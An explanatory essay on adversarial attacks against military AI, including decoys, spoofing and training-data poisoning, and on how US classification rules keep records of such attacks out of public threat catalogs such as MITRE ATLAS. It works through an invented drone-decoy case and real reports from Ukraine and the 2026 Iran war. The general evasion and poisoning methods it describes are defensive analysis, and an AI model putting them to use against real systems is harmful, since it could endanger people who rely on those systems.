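# How secrecy affects the sharing of attacks on military AI systems

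## Threat catalogs, attacks on military AI and the rules of secrecy

Armed forces use machine learning to identify people and objects in images and to predict when aircraft will need maintenance. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. An opponent who works out what a system has learned can make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

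Much of that study is public. Defenders and testers consult threat catalogs, which are structured lists of attack techniques and past cases, and anyone can download the two that matter most here. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains *ATLAS* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, as NIST AI 100-2.

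Information about attacks on military AI is harder to obtain. A force whose drones are fooled by an opponent learns about the attack through its own sensors and weapons, and governments guard information about both. Its observations may therefore never reach the catalogs that others use to plan their tests.

### How an opponent can mislead a learned system

An attacker can interfere with the scene in front of the sensor, the signal the sensor receives, or the data the model learns from.

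An opponent can deceive a military AI system by changing the scene it observes, without tampering with the equipment. The familiar method is a decoy, an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target, such as an inflatable missile launcher. An opponent can also deceive a learned model with a pattern that exploits how the model processes its input and need not fool a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an article for NATO's air power centre, describes how a few pieces of tape can make an autonomous vehicle swerve into the wrong lane, and gives the hypothetical example of a military classifier that mistakes an explosive device for a rock. The attacker does not need a copy of the model, because an input designed to confuse one model can also confuse another, a property researchers call transferability.

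The running example is an invented case in which, over three weeks, a drone's vehicle detector labels 18 of 24 patterned decoys as missile launchers but only 2 of 24 plain ones.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. If an opponent broadcasts imitation satellite-navigation signals, the drone can report a real truck as being ten kilometres from its true position. The vehicle detector has made no mistake, so retraining it would not help. Other spoofing does affect a learned model, for instance when false radar echoes reach a classifier that sorts aircraft by type. Some decoys also work by spoofing, such as a transmitter that imitates the radar of an air-defence battery.

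Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or update a model so that it learns something false. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, gave the example of a sonar classifier that can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones because someone tampered with its training data. MITRE notes in its entry on the technique that the false behaviour may persist in the trained model after the poisoned data is gone. The behaviour may also stay hidden until a particular input triggers it, in which case it is called a backdoor.

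One event can belong under two of these headings. If the operators in the invented case used the drone's pictures as training data and kept the detector's own labels, 18 images of decoys would enter the data labeled as missile launchers. The opponent's paint would then have poisoned the next model, perhaps unintentionally.

Neither Alhajjar nor Arif documents such an attack on a fielded military system; their military examples are hypothetical. The firmer evidence in the open literature concerns civilian systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs, and report that attacks on learned models have worked under real-world conditions.

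### What the catalogs hold and how a tester uses them

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2023) built it on the model of ATT&CK, its older catalog of conventional cyberattacks, and draws its contents from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points. The catalog has four main parts:

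- A tactic is something the adversary is trying to achieve, such as gaining access to a model. The July 2026 version has 16 of them.
- A technique is a way of achieving it, with a number, a description and a label for the kind of AI it affects.
- A mitigation is a security measure that can stop a technique from succeeding.
- A case study tells how a particular attack went. One that a contributor submitted concerns a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, where the losses came to more than $77 million.

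MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version of the catalog. Cunningham (2026) reported that the catalog has since added techniques, mitigations and case studies, along with a filter for what MITRE calls technique maturity, the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence, up to use in real attacks.

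NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy that gives attacks on AI systems consistent names, compiled from published research, conversations with experts and the authors' own work. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. An index gives each type of attack a number. Evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model, is NISTAML.022, and data poisoning is NISTAML.013. The document also covers defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance, and it excludes failures that no adversary caused, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

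Suppose a planner has to test the drone's vehicle detector before the invented decoys appear. The detector sorts images and writes no text, so the planner can set aside techniques that apply only to chatbots and other generative systems. The planner then considers what the opponent can reach. Soldiers in a field cannot log in to the drone's software, but they control the ground beneath it, and ATLAS counts access to the physical environment where a model's data is collected as a form of access to the model. This points the planner to the technique Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), which is labeled "Realized". Under the NIST scheme, the planner needs separate tests for white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model's internals, and black-box attacks, where the attacker doesn't, because that knowledge makes additional attacks possible. The planner can draw concrete set-ups from the case studies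 and choose mitigations to try before testing again. For some techniques, MITRE has also released ready-made attacks that run on Caldera, its tool for imitating adversaries.

The catalog's description of Evade AI Model mentions malware detectors, network scanning and biometric logins, but not decoys, paint, flying height or camera angle. "Realized" means that someone has used the technique against some system, which doesn't show that it works on a detector that looks for vehicles from above. The planner therefore has to guess which patterns would work. If the planner were allowed to read a report of the 24 patterned decoys, they could use an observation instead of a guess.

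### Who makes a fact secret, and who copies the marking

In the United States, that permission depends on *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009). The order set out a single system for classified information, which the government restricts by formal marking because its release could damage national security.

The order is still in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) and cited it as authority in a formal notice (ISOO, 2026). The order may eventually be revised or replaced. An interagency effort to update the rules began in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024, and the Public Interest Declassification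 Board, an advisory body, spent part of 2025 evaluating structural reform.

The order has three levels, which differ in the harm that an official can reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure:

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall within one of the subjects listed in the order, which include weapons systems. Information should be left unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and classified at the lower level if the doubt is about which level to use.

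To read a classified file, a person must have a favourable finding of eligibility (what people usually mean by a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who builds detectors for a different aircraft may therefore be unable to see the report on the drone, and may not know that it exists.

Very few people can decide that a new fact is secret. This power, called original classification authority, belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies, 694 of them at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. The analyst who first notices the 18 mislabelled decoys almost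 certainly lacks this authority. If the analyst believes that the finding is new and needs classifying, they must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide.

Usually, though, someone has already decided what is secret. People with clearances can generally do only derivative classification, which means they may summarise or reuse secret material if they copy its markings to the new document. They take the markings from the source itself or from a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a system or programme and the level of each. An official with original classification authority personally approves each guide. If the drone programme's guide lists the detector's error rates as Secret, the analyst who writes down "18 of 24" marks the figure Secret and cites the guide as the reason, without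 making a new judgement about the decoys. A document that draws on several classified sources also takes on the longest period of secrecy among them.

Much therefore depends on the guides, and the available evidence suggests that many are flawed. ISOO reviewed nine in fiscal year 2024, from the Department of Commerce, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency that ISOO inspected, none of the employees interviewed used the guide or knew that it existed. Inspectors also checked 161 classified documents and found errors in 34 per cent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so this figure does not mean that a third of the documents should not have been secret. The samples are also too small to represent the armed forces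 as a whole.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below the three levels of classification. It is not classified, but the government may not freely release it. It includes private, law enforcement and proprietary business information, so a manufacturer's confidential account of how it trained the drone's detector could fall under it. Agencies previously used their own markings and handling rules, and the change to a common system is slow. About half of federal agencies had a finished policy at the end of fiscal year 2024. The Department of Defense was among them, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the end of 2029 as its target date. The rules for classified and controlled unclassified information both remain current, and in March 2026 ISOO (2026) issued guidance on using AI tools with either kind. Removing every classified line from a report may therefore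 not be enough to allow its release in a public catalog.

### Why a catalog and a secret pull apart

A threat catalog is useful because many people can read it. Company engineers and academics test their systems against the same list that soldiers use, and they send back cases of their own. Keeping an attack secret means limiting who can read about it, which conflicts with this sharing even when civilians and the military want to cooperate.

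The case for secrecy is serious because opponents also read catalogs. ATLAS lists searching for published research on AI vulnerabilities as an adversary technique (AML.T0001). In the invented case, the opponent knows what it painted on the decoys but may not know that the paint worked 18 times in 24. A public entry would reveal that result and give the opponent a reason to paint more.

The transferability of attacks is an argument against secrecy. A pattern that fools one detector may fool others, including detectors built by allies and by companies whose engineers have no clearance and don't know to look for it. Keeping the pattern secret protects the drone that has already met the decoys but leaves other systems exposed. The delay can also be long. If an official cannot settle on an earlier date, the order's standard term of secrecy is 10 years, extendable to 25. By comparison, MITRE lists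 five updates to ATLAS between March and October 2025.

MITRE runs federally funded research centres, so some of its staff may well hold the clearances to read about a secret attack, but they could not publish what they read in a public list. MITRE has looked for ways around this problem. In 2023 it began work with a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI systems, and it was developing protected or anonymised reporting for organisations that wanted to share incidents. Anonymity suits a bank that does not want to be named, but it helps an air force much less, because an anonymous report would still reveal the success rate of the decoys.

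## Recording a suspected attack on a military AI system

A crew can report the decoys as an attack only if it notices that the detector was wrong, suspects that an opponent caused the error, and records it as interference with a model rather than as a software fault or a wasted flight. If the crew misses any of these steps, the observation is lost before any classification guide applies to it.

### Why crews miss an attack

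A detector that mistakes a decoy for a real launcher gives no warning, and its confidence score may be just as high as for a real one. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) describes a laboratory demonstration in which researchers changed the colours of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to see. A model then identified the panda as a gibbon with very high confidence.

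The crew therefore has to learn of the mistake another way, such as from a closer picture or the discovery that a strike hit a plywood decoy. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, states that operators who are unsure of an identification in the moment can, in principle, verify it and retrain the model if it was wrong.

A fast campaign leaves little time for verification. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir that combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, electronic communications and other sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but Klare also reports the worry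 that they will come to approve whatever the system proposes, a habit known as automation bias. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior military official who had worked to deploy AI in combat thought the urgency of deployment might explain this.

A crew can also notice the problem and fix it without leaving a record. In the CSIS transcript *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, from September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described a plan to let users in the field retrain image-recognition models themselves by labelling new pictures and sending them off for retraining. Moore explained that an enemy may start covering things with tarpaulins or using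 different vehicles, and that if a new model takes six months, the enemy can change again. The plan is sensible, but a label such as "decoy" doesn't record who changed the object's appearance or why. Unless somebody also writes a report, other units may receive the better model without learning about the attack, and units with a different model won't get the fix or a warning.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

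Learned models often make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that military AI systems are becoming complex enough to have accidents in normal use, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure.

The detector's output cannot show whether a failure resulted from an attack, as an example from Starck and colleagues illustrates. An opponent who knows that a model learned to recognise tanks in desert camouflage can repaint its tanks in woodland colours to evade it. But an army that repaints its tanks because it has moved to a forest will cause the same failure. The two cases differ only in motive, so the pictures and wrong labels would be identical.

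False data can also arise without an enemy. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likely cause, and Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear. He reports no sign that Iran tampered with the maps. On this account, recording the strike as data poisoning would wrongly blame an attacker for an American failure to update a record.

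The best way for the crew to test a suspected cause is to compare the same model's outputs for similar objects with and without it, recorded by the same sensor in the same conditions. Engineers can then try to reproduce the error by photographing a truck of their own from the air, first with the suspected pattern on it and then with the pattern removed. If the error occurs only when the pattern is present, the pattern is causing it.

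The opponent's later behaviour can be evidence of intent. If that behaviour changes soon after each retraining, somebody is probably watching the results. Starck and colleagues describe how an adversary could send out different types of vehicle, observe which ones draw a response, and gradually learn what the model treats as a threat.

It is harder to establish whether a decoy was meant for people or for software. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a clear case of deceiving people. In January 2025 Édouard Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, faked a radio call from a trench, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person to check the position. The soldiers' reaction was the evidence of deception, and no software had to misclassify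 anything.

Analysts can test a painted decoy by showing the pictures to people who have not seen the detector's labels and asking them to pick out the launchers. If both the people and the detector identify the decoy as a launcher, its maker could have meant to fool either. If only the detector does, the pattern exploits a weakness in the software, although the opponent may have produced it by chance while painting ordinary camouflage.

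### What the record should contain

A record is useful if a tester who was not there can recreate the conditions and see whether the failure happens again. The table shows seven completed fields for the invented case.

| Field | Why a tester needs it | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| System and model version | Retraining can remove a weakness or create one | Vehicle detector on a surveillance drone, version 3, with no update during the three weeks |
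| Sensor | A pattern visible to one sensor may be invisible to another | Daylight colour camera pointing straight down |
| Conditions | Light, height and background all affect the picture | 1,500 metres, clear weather, late morning, dry farmland; both kinds of decoy in the same four fields |
| Outputs | The tester must know exactly what the model got wrong | "Missile launcher" for 18 of 24 patterned decoys and 2 of 24 plain ones; original pictures and confidence scores attached. A second drone flew low over every object and confirmed that all 48 were decoys |
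| Baseline error | A failure rate means little without a normal rate beside it | 2 of 24, from the plain decoys; no earlier test of this version used decoys |
| Suspected method | It connects the event to a known technique | Evasion by a painted pattern (AML.T0015 in ATLAS, NISTAML.022 in the NIST taxonomy) |
| Evidence of intent | It separates an attack from an accident | The same pattern on all 24 decoys; no captured order or intercepted message. Graded "suspected" |

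Several of these entries, the error rates above all, may be secret as soon as the analyst writes them down.

The detector mislabelled 75 per cent of the patterned decoys and 8 per cent of the plain ones. If the paint made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this wide would be about 1 in 220,000 by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. The rates themselves are much less certain because there were only 24 decoys of each kind. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 90 per cent for the patterned decoys and from about 1 to 27 per cent for the plain ones. A planner can be confident that the patterned decoys were more likely to be mislabelled, but should not treat 75 per cent as a fixed property of the paint.

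The calculation also assumes that the two groups differed only in their paint. If the patterned decoys had stood in one field at noon and the plain ones in another at dusk, the light might explain the whole difference in results. The analyst can reject that explanation because, according to the record, both kinds stood in the same fields at the same time of day.

The second drone's route also matters. Crews naturally look again at whatever the detector has flagged. If the second drone had visited only the objects labelled as launchers, it would have found 18 patterned decoys and 2 plain ones and missed the other 28. Nobody could then have worked out a failure rate for either kind.

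The comparison is good evidence that the pattern, or something that always came with it, caused the errors. It does not show that the opponent designed the pattern to defeat software. The paint may add convincing wheels and a missile tube, making the patterned decoys better models of a launcher. A human analyst would then make the same mistake, which the blind test with people would reveal. In the invented case nobody has run that test yet, so the analyst writes "suspected". The figures also do not show that the pattern would fool version 4 or an infrared camera, or that it could hide a real launcher.

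### Tyres on Russian bombers

Public reports of real battlefield cases give far less detail. In the best-known case, satellite images from August 2023 showed car or aircraft tyres spread over the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Later images showed tyres on other types of aircraft. The defence news site TWZ suggested in *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and confuse cruise missiles that find their targets by matching images, but it added that nobody knew how well this worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russian Air Force Trades Efficacy for Survival Over Ukraine, USAFE Boss Says* gave a simpler explanation, that the tyres protect the planes against drone strikes and perhaps make them look cooler to a heat sensor.

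The American explanation came a year later, in the discussion where Moore described retraining in the field. Moore gave a "classic unclassified example": if you look for a plane from above and someone has put tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." Moore did not name Russia, describe a test or report that a weapon had missed. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, which goes further than the transcript.

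Even if TWZ is right about the tyres' purpose, the seekers they were meant to confuse may not have used machine learning. TWZ says these seekers compare what they detect with a library of data loaded before launch, which software can do without machine learning. The photographs establish that the tyres were there. Moore's remark is good evidence, though it gives no figures, that such a covering can interfere with image-recognition models. There is no public evidence that the tyres saved a bomber by fooling such a model.

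Moore described the example as "unclassified." An official speaking in public has to choose an example free of restrictions, so the audience cannot tell whether it is the best one available or only the best one Moore could mention.

The same TWZ article contains firmer evidence that armed forces now consider an adversary's software when they design their own decoys. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 fighter was no longer enough, because an adversary with advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He wanted decoys that imitate an aircraft's signature and its daily pattern of activity.

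### Decoy drones and false positions in Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes them look enough like armed Shahed or Geran drones that defenders treat them as threats. According to media reports that Maurin cites, decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

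The lens alters the radar return before any classifier or human operator judges it. A defender without AI would face the same choice between firing an expensive missile and risking that the drone is armed. The Russian decoys are therefore a well-documented case of deception, but little documentation shows that they were an attack on AI.

Maurin would like deception to extend to the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but states that "the effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result." The reaction Maurin observed at the trench was a human one. Maurin also expects any advantage to be temporary, since a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a decoy will learn to recognise it, and presents both the early success and the later recognition as hypotheses. This caution is more credible because Maurin founded Fog Defence, a company that develops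 decoys, and so has a commercial reason to claim more.

Evidence about satellite navigation has a similar gap. Kunertova's study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, cites the war in Ukraine as proof that GPS jamming already shapes combat. It also lists spoofed sensors among the ways to attack military AI, but names no case in which false navigation signals fooled a learned model. Jamming drowns out the signal and leaves the receiver without a position, which a crew will probably notice. A spoofed position looks normal, so it is more likely to corrupt a record, even when the detector has worked perfectly. To distinguish navigation errors from detector errors, the crew should log the reported position alongside an independent estimate, such as one from landmarks in the picture.

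### Deception in the 2026 Iran war

The Iran war seems an obvious place to look for attacks on military AI, because one side relied heavily on Maven and the other had long experience with dummy launchers. The most substantial report of decoys, i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, relays a *New York Times* account of US intelligence assessments, written after about five weeks of fighting. According to that account, Iran had widely used decoy sites, which may have drawn strikes away from working equipment, and analysts believed that many of the places struck held dummy installations.

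Some disguises failed. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* reports a US military statement about launchers that American forces had found and hit. Such a statement covers only the disguises that somebody saw through. By contrast, *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from Iranian state media outlet Press TV, examined footage of US strikes in July and concluded that the strikes were hitting empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Both accounts come from parties to the war that have an interest in whether the disguises appear to have worked.

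None of these reports explains how a decoy got onto a target list. A learned model may have mislabelled a satellite image, an analyst may have misread the same image, or the site may have come from an old file. Maven combines imagery, radar and communications, so even its operators might struggle to find the source of a mistake.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. This is evidence against widespread malfunction but weaker evidence against deception, because a detector that mistakes a convincing decoy for a launcher is also performing as programmed.

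American forces also used decoys. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports wreckage that is the clearest evidence so far of US air-launched decoys over Iran. The wreckage does not show whether the decoys deceived Iranian air defences, or whether those defences used machine learning.

Much of the Iranian deception that the public saw never happened. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) identified a widely shared video of an inflating Iranian tank as a fairly obvious AI fake. Other posts showed "satellite" pictures of aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground to attract missiles. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found digital watermarks for AI-generated content in the pictures, and found no confirmation of such an operation from any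 Iranian authority.

The painted-aircraft story became linked to a real event. On 4 March the Israeli military released a video that it said showed a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, and social media users speculated that the helicopter was a decoy. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation. Anyone compiling cases from open sources would have had to discard the most vivid ones, and the US intelligence assessments that might replace them were not public.

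### Data as a target

The public accounts of the Iran war describe physical decoys and disguises, but do not report that either side corrupted the data behind the other's models. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that this kind of attack is becoming attractive. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting systems that analyse large amounts of data to support military decisions, and dependence on such analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The paper adds that the consequences for civilian uses of data could also be profound. Its argument about incentives is persuasive, but it does not document an attack.

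The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that if the United States may covertly degrade an adversary's AI, it must expect adversaries to try the same. Its examples are again hypothetical, such as a surveillance model that misreads a battlefield because someone contaminated its terrain data.

Poisoning would be especially difficult to record because the cause can precede the failure by years. Starck and colleagues imagine an opponent that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, knowing that foreign intelligence services are photographing the vehicles to train a model. The model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. In wartime, the opponent removes the stars so that the model misses its vehicles, or paints them on civilian vehicles so that the model reports those as enemy armour.

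The crew that saw this failure would have nothing unusual to photograph, only plain vehicles that the detector had missed. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which images that version of the model was trained on, when they were collected and where they came from. A version number alone would not be enough, so the crew's record has to be traceable to the training data.

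## Deciding which facts in the report are secret

The crew's record of the invented case has seven completed fields, and most of them hold several facts. The classification order applies to information rather than whole documents, so the paint on the decoys, the height of the drone and the figure "18 of 24" each need a separate decision. If the drone programme's classification guide has not already settled a decision, an official with original classification authority makes it.

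### What the official must establish

Under Executive Order 13526, the official can classify a fact only if the US government owns it, produced it or controls it. The official must also be able to describe the expected damage, and the fact must belong to one of eight subjects in section 1.4. For the drone, the subjects that matter most are:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations (1.4(a));
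- intelligence activities, intelligence sources or methods, and cryptology (1.4(c));
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, projects or plans relating to national security (1.4(g)).

This list excludes very little from a battlefield report, because almost everything a military drone records concerns an operation, and almost any result from its detector describes a capability or a vulnerability. The decision therefore depends mostly on the finding of damage, which means harm to national defence or foreign relations. The official should consider how sensitive, valuable and useful the information is and where it came from. The case for classifying a fact is poor if the official cannot say what an opponent would gain from it.

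Nobody can go to court to enforce the rule that information should stay unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), which draws together reviews of 13 agencies, describes a case at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had classified some of the data in a scientific report, even though the report acknowledged doubts about whether releasing those data would threaten national security. When inspectors asked why, the agency's security office explained the threat to their satisfaction.

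### The invented record, field by field

The table applies these tests to the invented record.

| Field | Facts with a possible ground for secrecy | Facts with little or no ground |
|---|---|---|
| System and model version | "No update during the three weeks", which shows how long a weakness stays open (vulnerabilities) | That the drone carries a vehicle detector, if the air force has already announced it |
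| Sensor | The camera's resolution, if it is not public (capabilities) | That a colour camera works in daylight |
| Conditions | Height and location of the flights (operations) | Clear weather and dry farmland, which anyone in the fields could see |
| Outputs | "18 of 24", the pictures and the confidence scores (vulnerabilities); the second drone's low pass (operations) | That the opponent put out decoys |
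| Baseline error | "2 of 24" (capabilities) | None |
| Suspected method | The link between this pattern and this detector (vulnerabilities) | The technique's name and its numbers in the public catalogs |
| Evidence of intent | "No captured order or intercepted message" (intelligence sources and methods) | That all 24 decoys carried the same paint |

The outputs have the clearest grounds for secrecy, because they describe a weakness in a system that is still flying. The statement about intent is easier to overlook because it seems to report nothing, but an opponent who read it would learn that the Americans had not intercepted its messages about the decoys. If an ally had supplied such a message, the order would presume that its unauthorized release causes damage, and the ally's wishes would affect who else could see it.

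Some facts in the right-hand column also need care. The opponent knows that it put out 48 decoys, but it may not know that the second drone found and identified every one. The report can safely mention that there were decoys, but giving the full count would reveal that American surveillance had identified them all.

The suspected method is the hardest fact in the report to justify keeping secret. Anyone can look up AML.T0015, so an opponent learns nothing from the number alone. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. A general finding that painted patterns can mislead image classifiers would be hard to classify under these rules, but officials could more easily classify a finding that this pattern misleads this drone.

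A fact can also stay unpublished without being classified. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported in 2026 on a proposal that would let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information. If Congress adopted it, the Pentagon could refuse a request for the drone's sensor details even after an official had found no ground for classifying them, as long as they fell into that category.

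### Reasons an official may not use

Section 1.7 forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment is relevant here because a detector that fails on three-quarters of a set of painted decoys embarrasses the office that bought it and the company that built it. The company's competitors would also like to see the failure rate.

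The ban is difficult to apply because it depends on the official's purpose. The figure that embarrasses the programme also describes a vulnerability, so an official who mainly wants to avoid bad publicity can truthfully cite section 1.4(g). Suppose the record also said that version 3 had missed an update because an office forgot to renew a contract. The official may not classify the forgotten contract to conceal an administrative error, but could classify the missed update because an opponent could learn from it that the weakness is still there.

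The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) found some over-classification at the Pentagon, but the inspectors did not believe that it had hidden wrongdoing, prevented embarrassment or served any other prohibited purpose. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because motive is hard to infer from a document. Still, it suggests that ordinary mistakes and habits deserve more attention than cover-ups.

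### What an opponent would learn from publication

The best argument for classifying the results is that an opponent would learn from a published success that its decoy works. An opponent watching a drone pass overhead cannot see what label the software gave each object.

That gain can be estimated for the invented case. An opponent that doesn't know which design works might build 50 patterned decoys and 50 plain ones. At the recorded rates, the detector would mislabel about 42 of the 100. If publication persuaded the opponent to build only patterned decoys, the detector would mislabel about 75. Both figures are rough, but the gain would be large and the only added expense would be paint.

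Publishing a failed attack also helps the opponent, because it shows what to change. Six patterned decoys did not fool the detector. If the pictures showed that those six had faded or stood in shadow, the opponent could repaint or move them. The confidence scores might help even more, since an attacker who can see how they change from one pattern to the next can improve the pattern step by step. Governments sometimes accept this risk. During the Iran war the US military announced that it had found and hit launchers disguised as trucks, which gave Iran a reason to try another disguise.

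The Pentagon's inspector general warned in an audit that marking information too low can lead to disclosures that "inform threat actors about critical DoD programs and systems" (quoted in Nextgov, *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds*, 2022). In July 2026, after President Trump said that one of his officials could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, damage relations with other countries and get people killed (DiMolfetta, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, 2026). Disclosure can make a cyber exploit worthless because the target can then repair the flaw. In the drone's case, publication would instead show an opponent a flaw on the American side.

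The argument weakens when the opponent can already see the result. If missiles had struck 18 patterned decoys and only 2 plain ones, the opponent could count the craters, so publishing the number of strikes would reveal little. But the opponent could not tell from the craters whether software or a human analyst had made the mistake, so the detector's labels could still be worth protecting.

The case for keeping an attack method secret is even weaker when the method is already in open research. Anyone designing decoys can read that patterns sometimes defeat image classifiers, but they cannot learn from the literature whether a particular pattern works on a particular military detector at 1,500 metres. Open research therefore does much less to weaken the case for keeping that result secret.

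The order also requires an official to set a date or an event for declassification. The event could be the retirement of version 3, which would fit the drone better than the standard 10 years, although the official would first have to check that version 4 and other systems in use had not inherited the weakness. Information should also be declassified as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification, but somebody has to review the marking and change it. Under section 1.1(c), even a leak of the same information does not automatically declassify it.

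By this reasoning, an official should protect the success rate, the pictures and the confidence scores while version 3 is flying. The official has much less reason to protect the fact that an opponent has tried painted decoys against an aerial detector.

### How one secret fact raises the whole report

A document's overall marking follows its most secret part. If "18 of 24" is Secret and the other facts are unclassified, the whole report is Secret, and staff have to store and send it accordingly. To limit this, the order requires the originating agency to show which portions are classified and at what level. When only a small part is secret, the writer should put that part in a classified addendum, where practicable, or prepare a version at the lowest possible level.

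Portion marking works only if the writer separates the facts. Suppose the analyst puts the weather, the height and the success rate in one paragraph. The whole paragraph is marked at the level of its most secret fact, and a colleague who later copies only the weather may copy the "Secret" marking with it. According to the council's summary, inspectors at the Department of Transportation warned about this practice but found no case there of it causing over-classification. Inspectors at the State Department did find a related mistake by an employee who had copied the markings from an earlier telegram to a new one that contained no classified information. She told them that she had not taken the mandatory training.

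A broad classification guide can have the same effect before anyone writes the report. It might make "detector performance in operations" Secret, rather than only the detector's error rate against a particular object. That could also cover the weather, the height and the painted pattern, because they help explain the performance. The analyst cannot mark those facts lower, because derivative classifiers must respect the original decision.

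The audit that Nextgov reported, the DoD Inspector General's *Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification Guides*, projected that officials had failed to develop or maintain 1,257 of the 1,501 guides according to department rules. They could not find, or had improperly cancelled, the other 244. The inspectors expected at least one type of error in every guide. Some of these errors are failures to maintain a guide, so the audit does not show that every guide classifies too much, but it gives an analyst little reason to assume that a guide is current.

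In December 2022 the Department of Defense (2022) reported that its organisations were reducing and consolidating their guides, and that it expected this to make decisions clearer and more consistent. Consolidation should help if two programmes have been marking the same fact differently, but it could make the problem worse if a guide that covers more systems uses vaguer entries. The department's Inspector General still lists one of the audit's recommendations as open.

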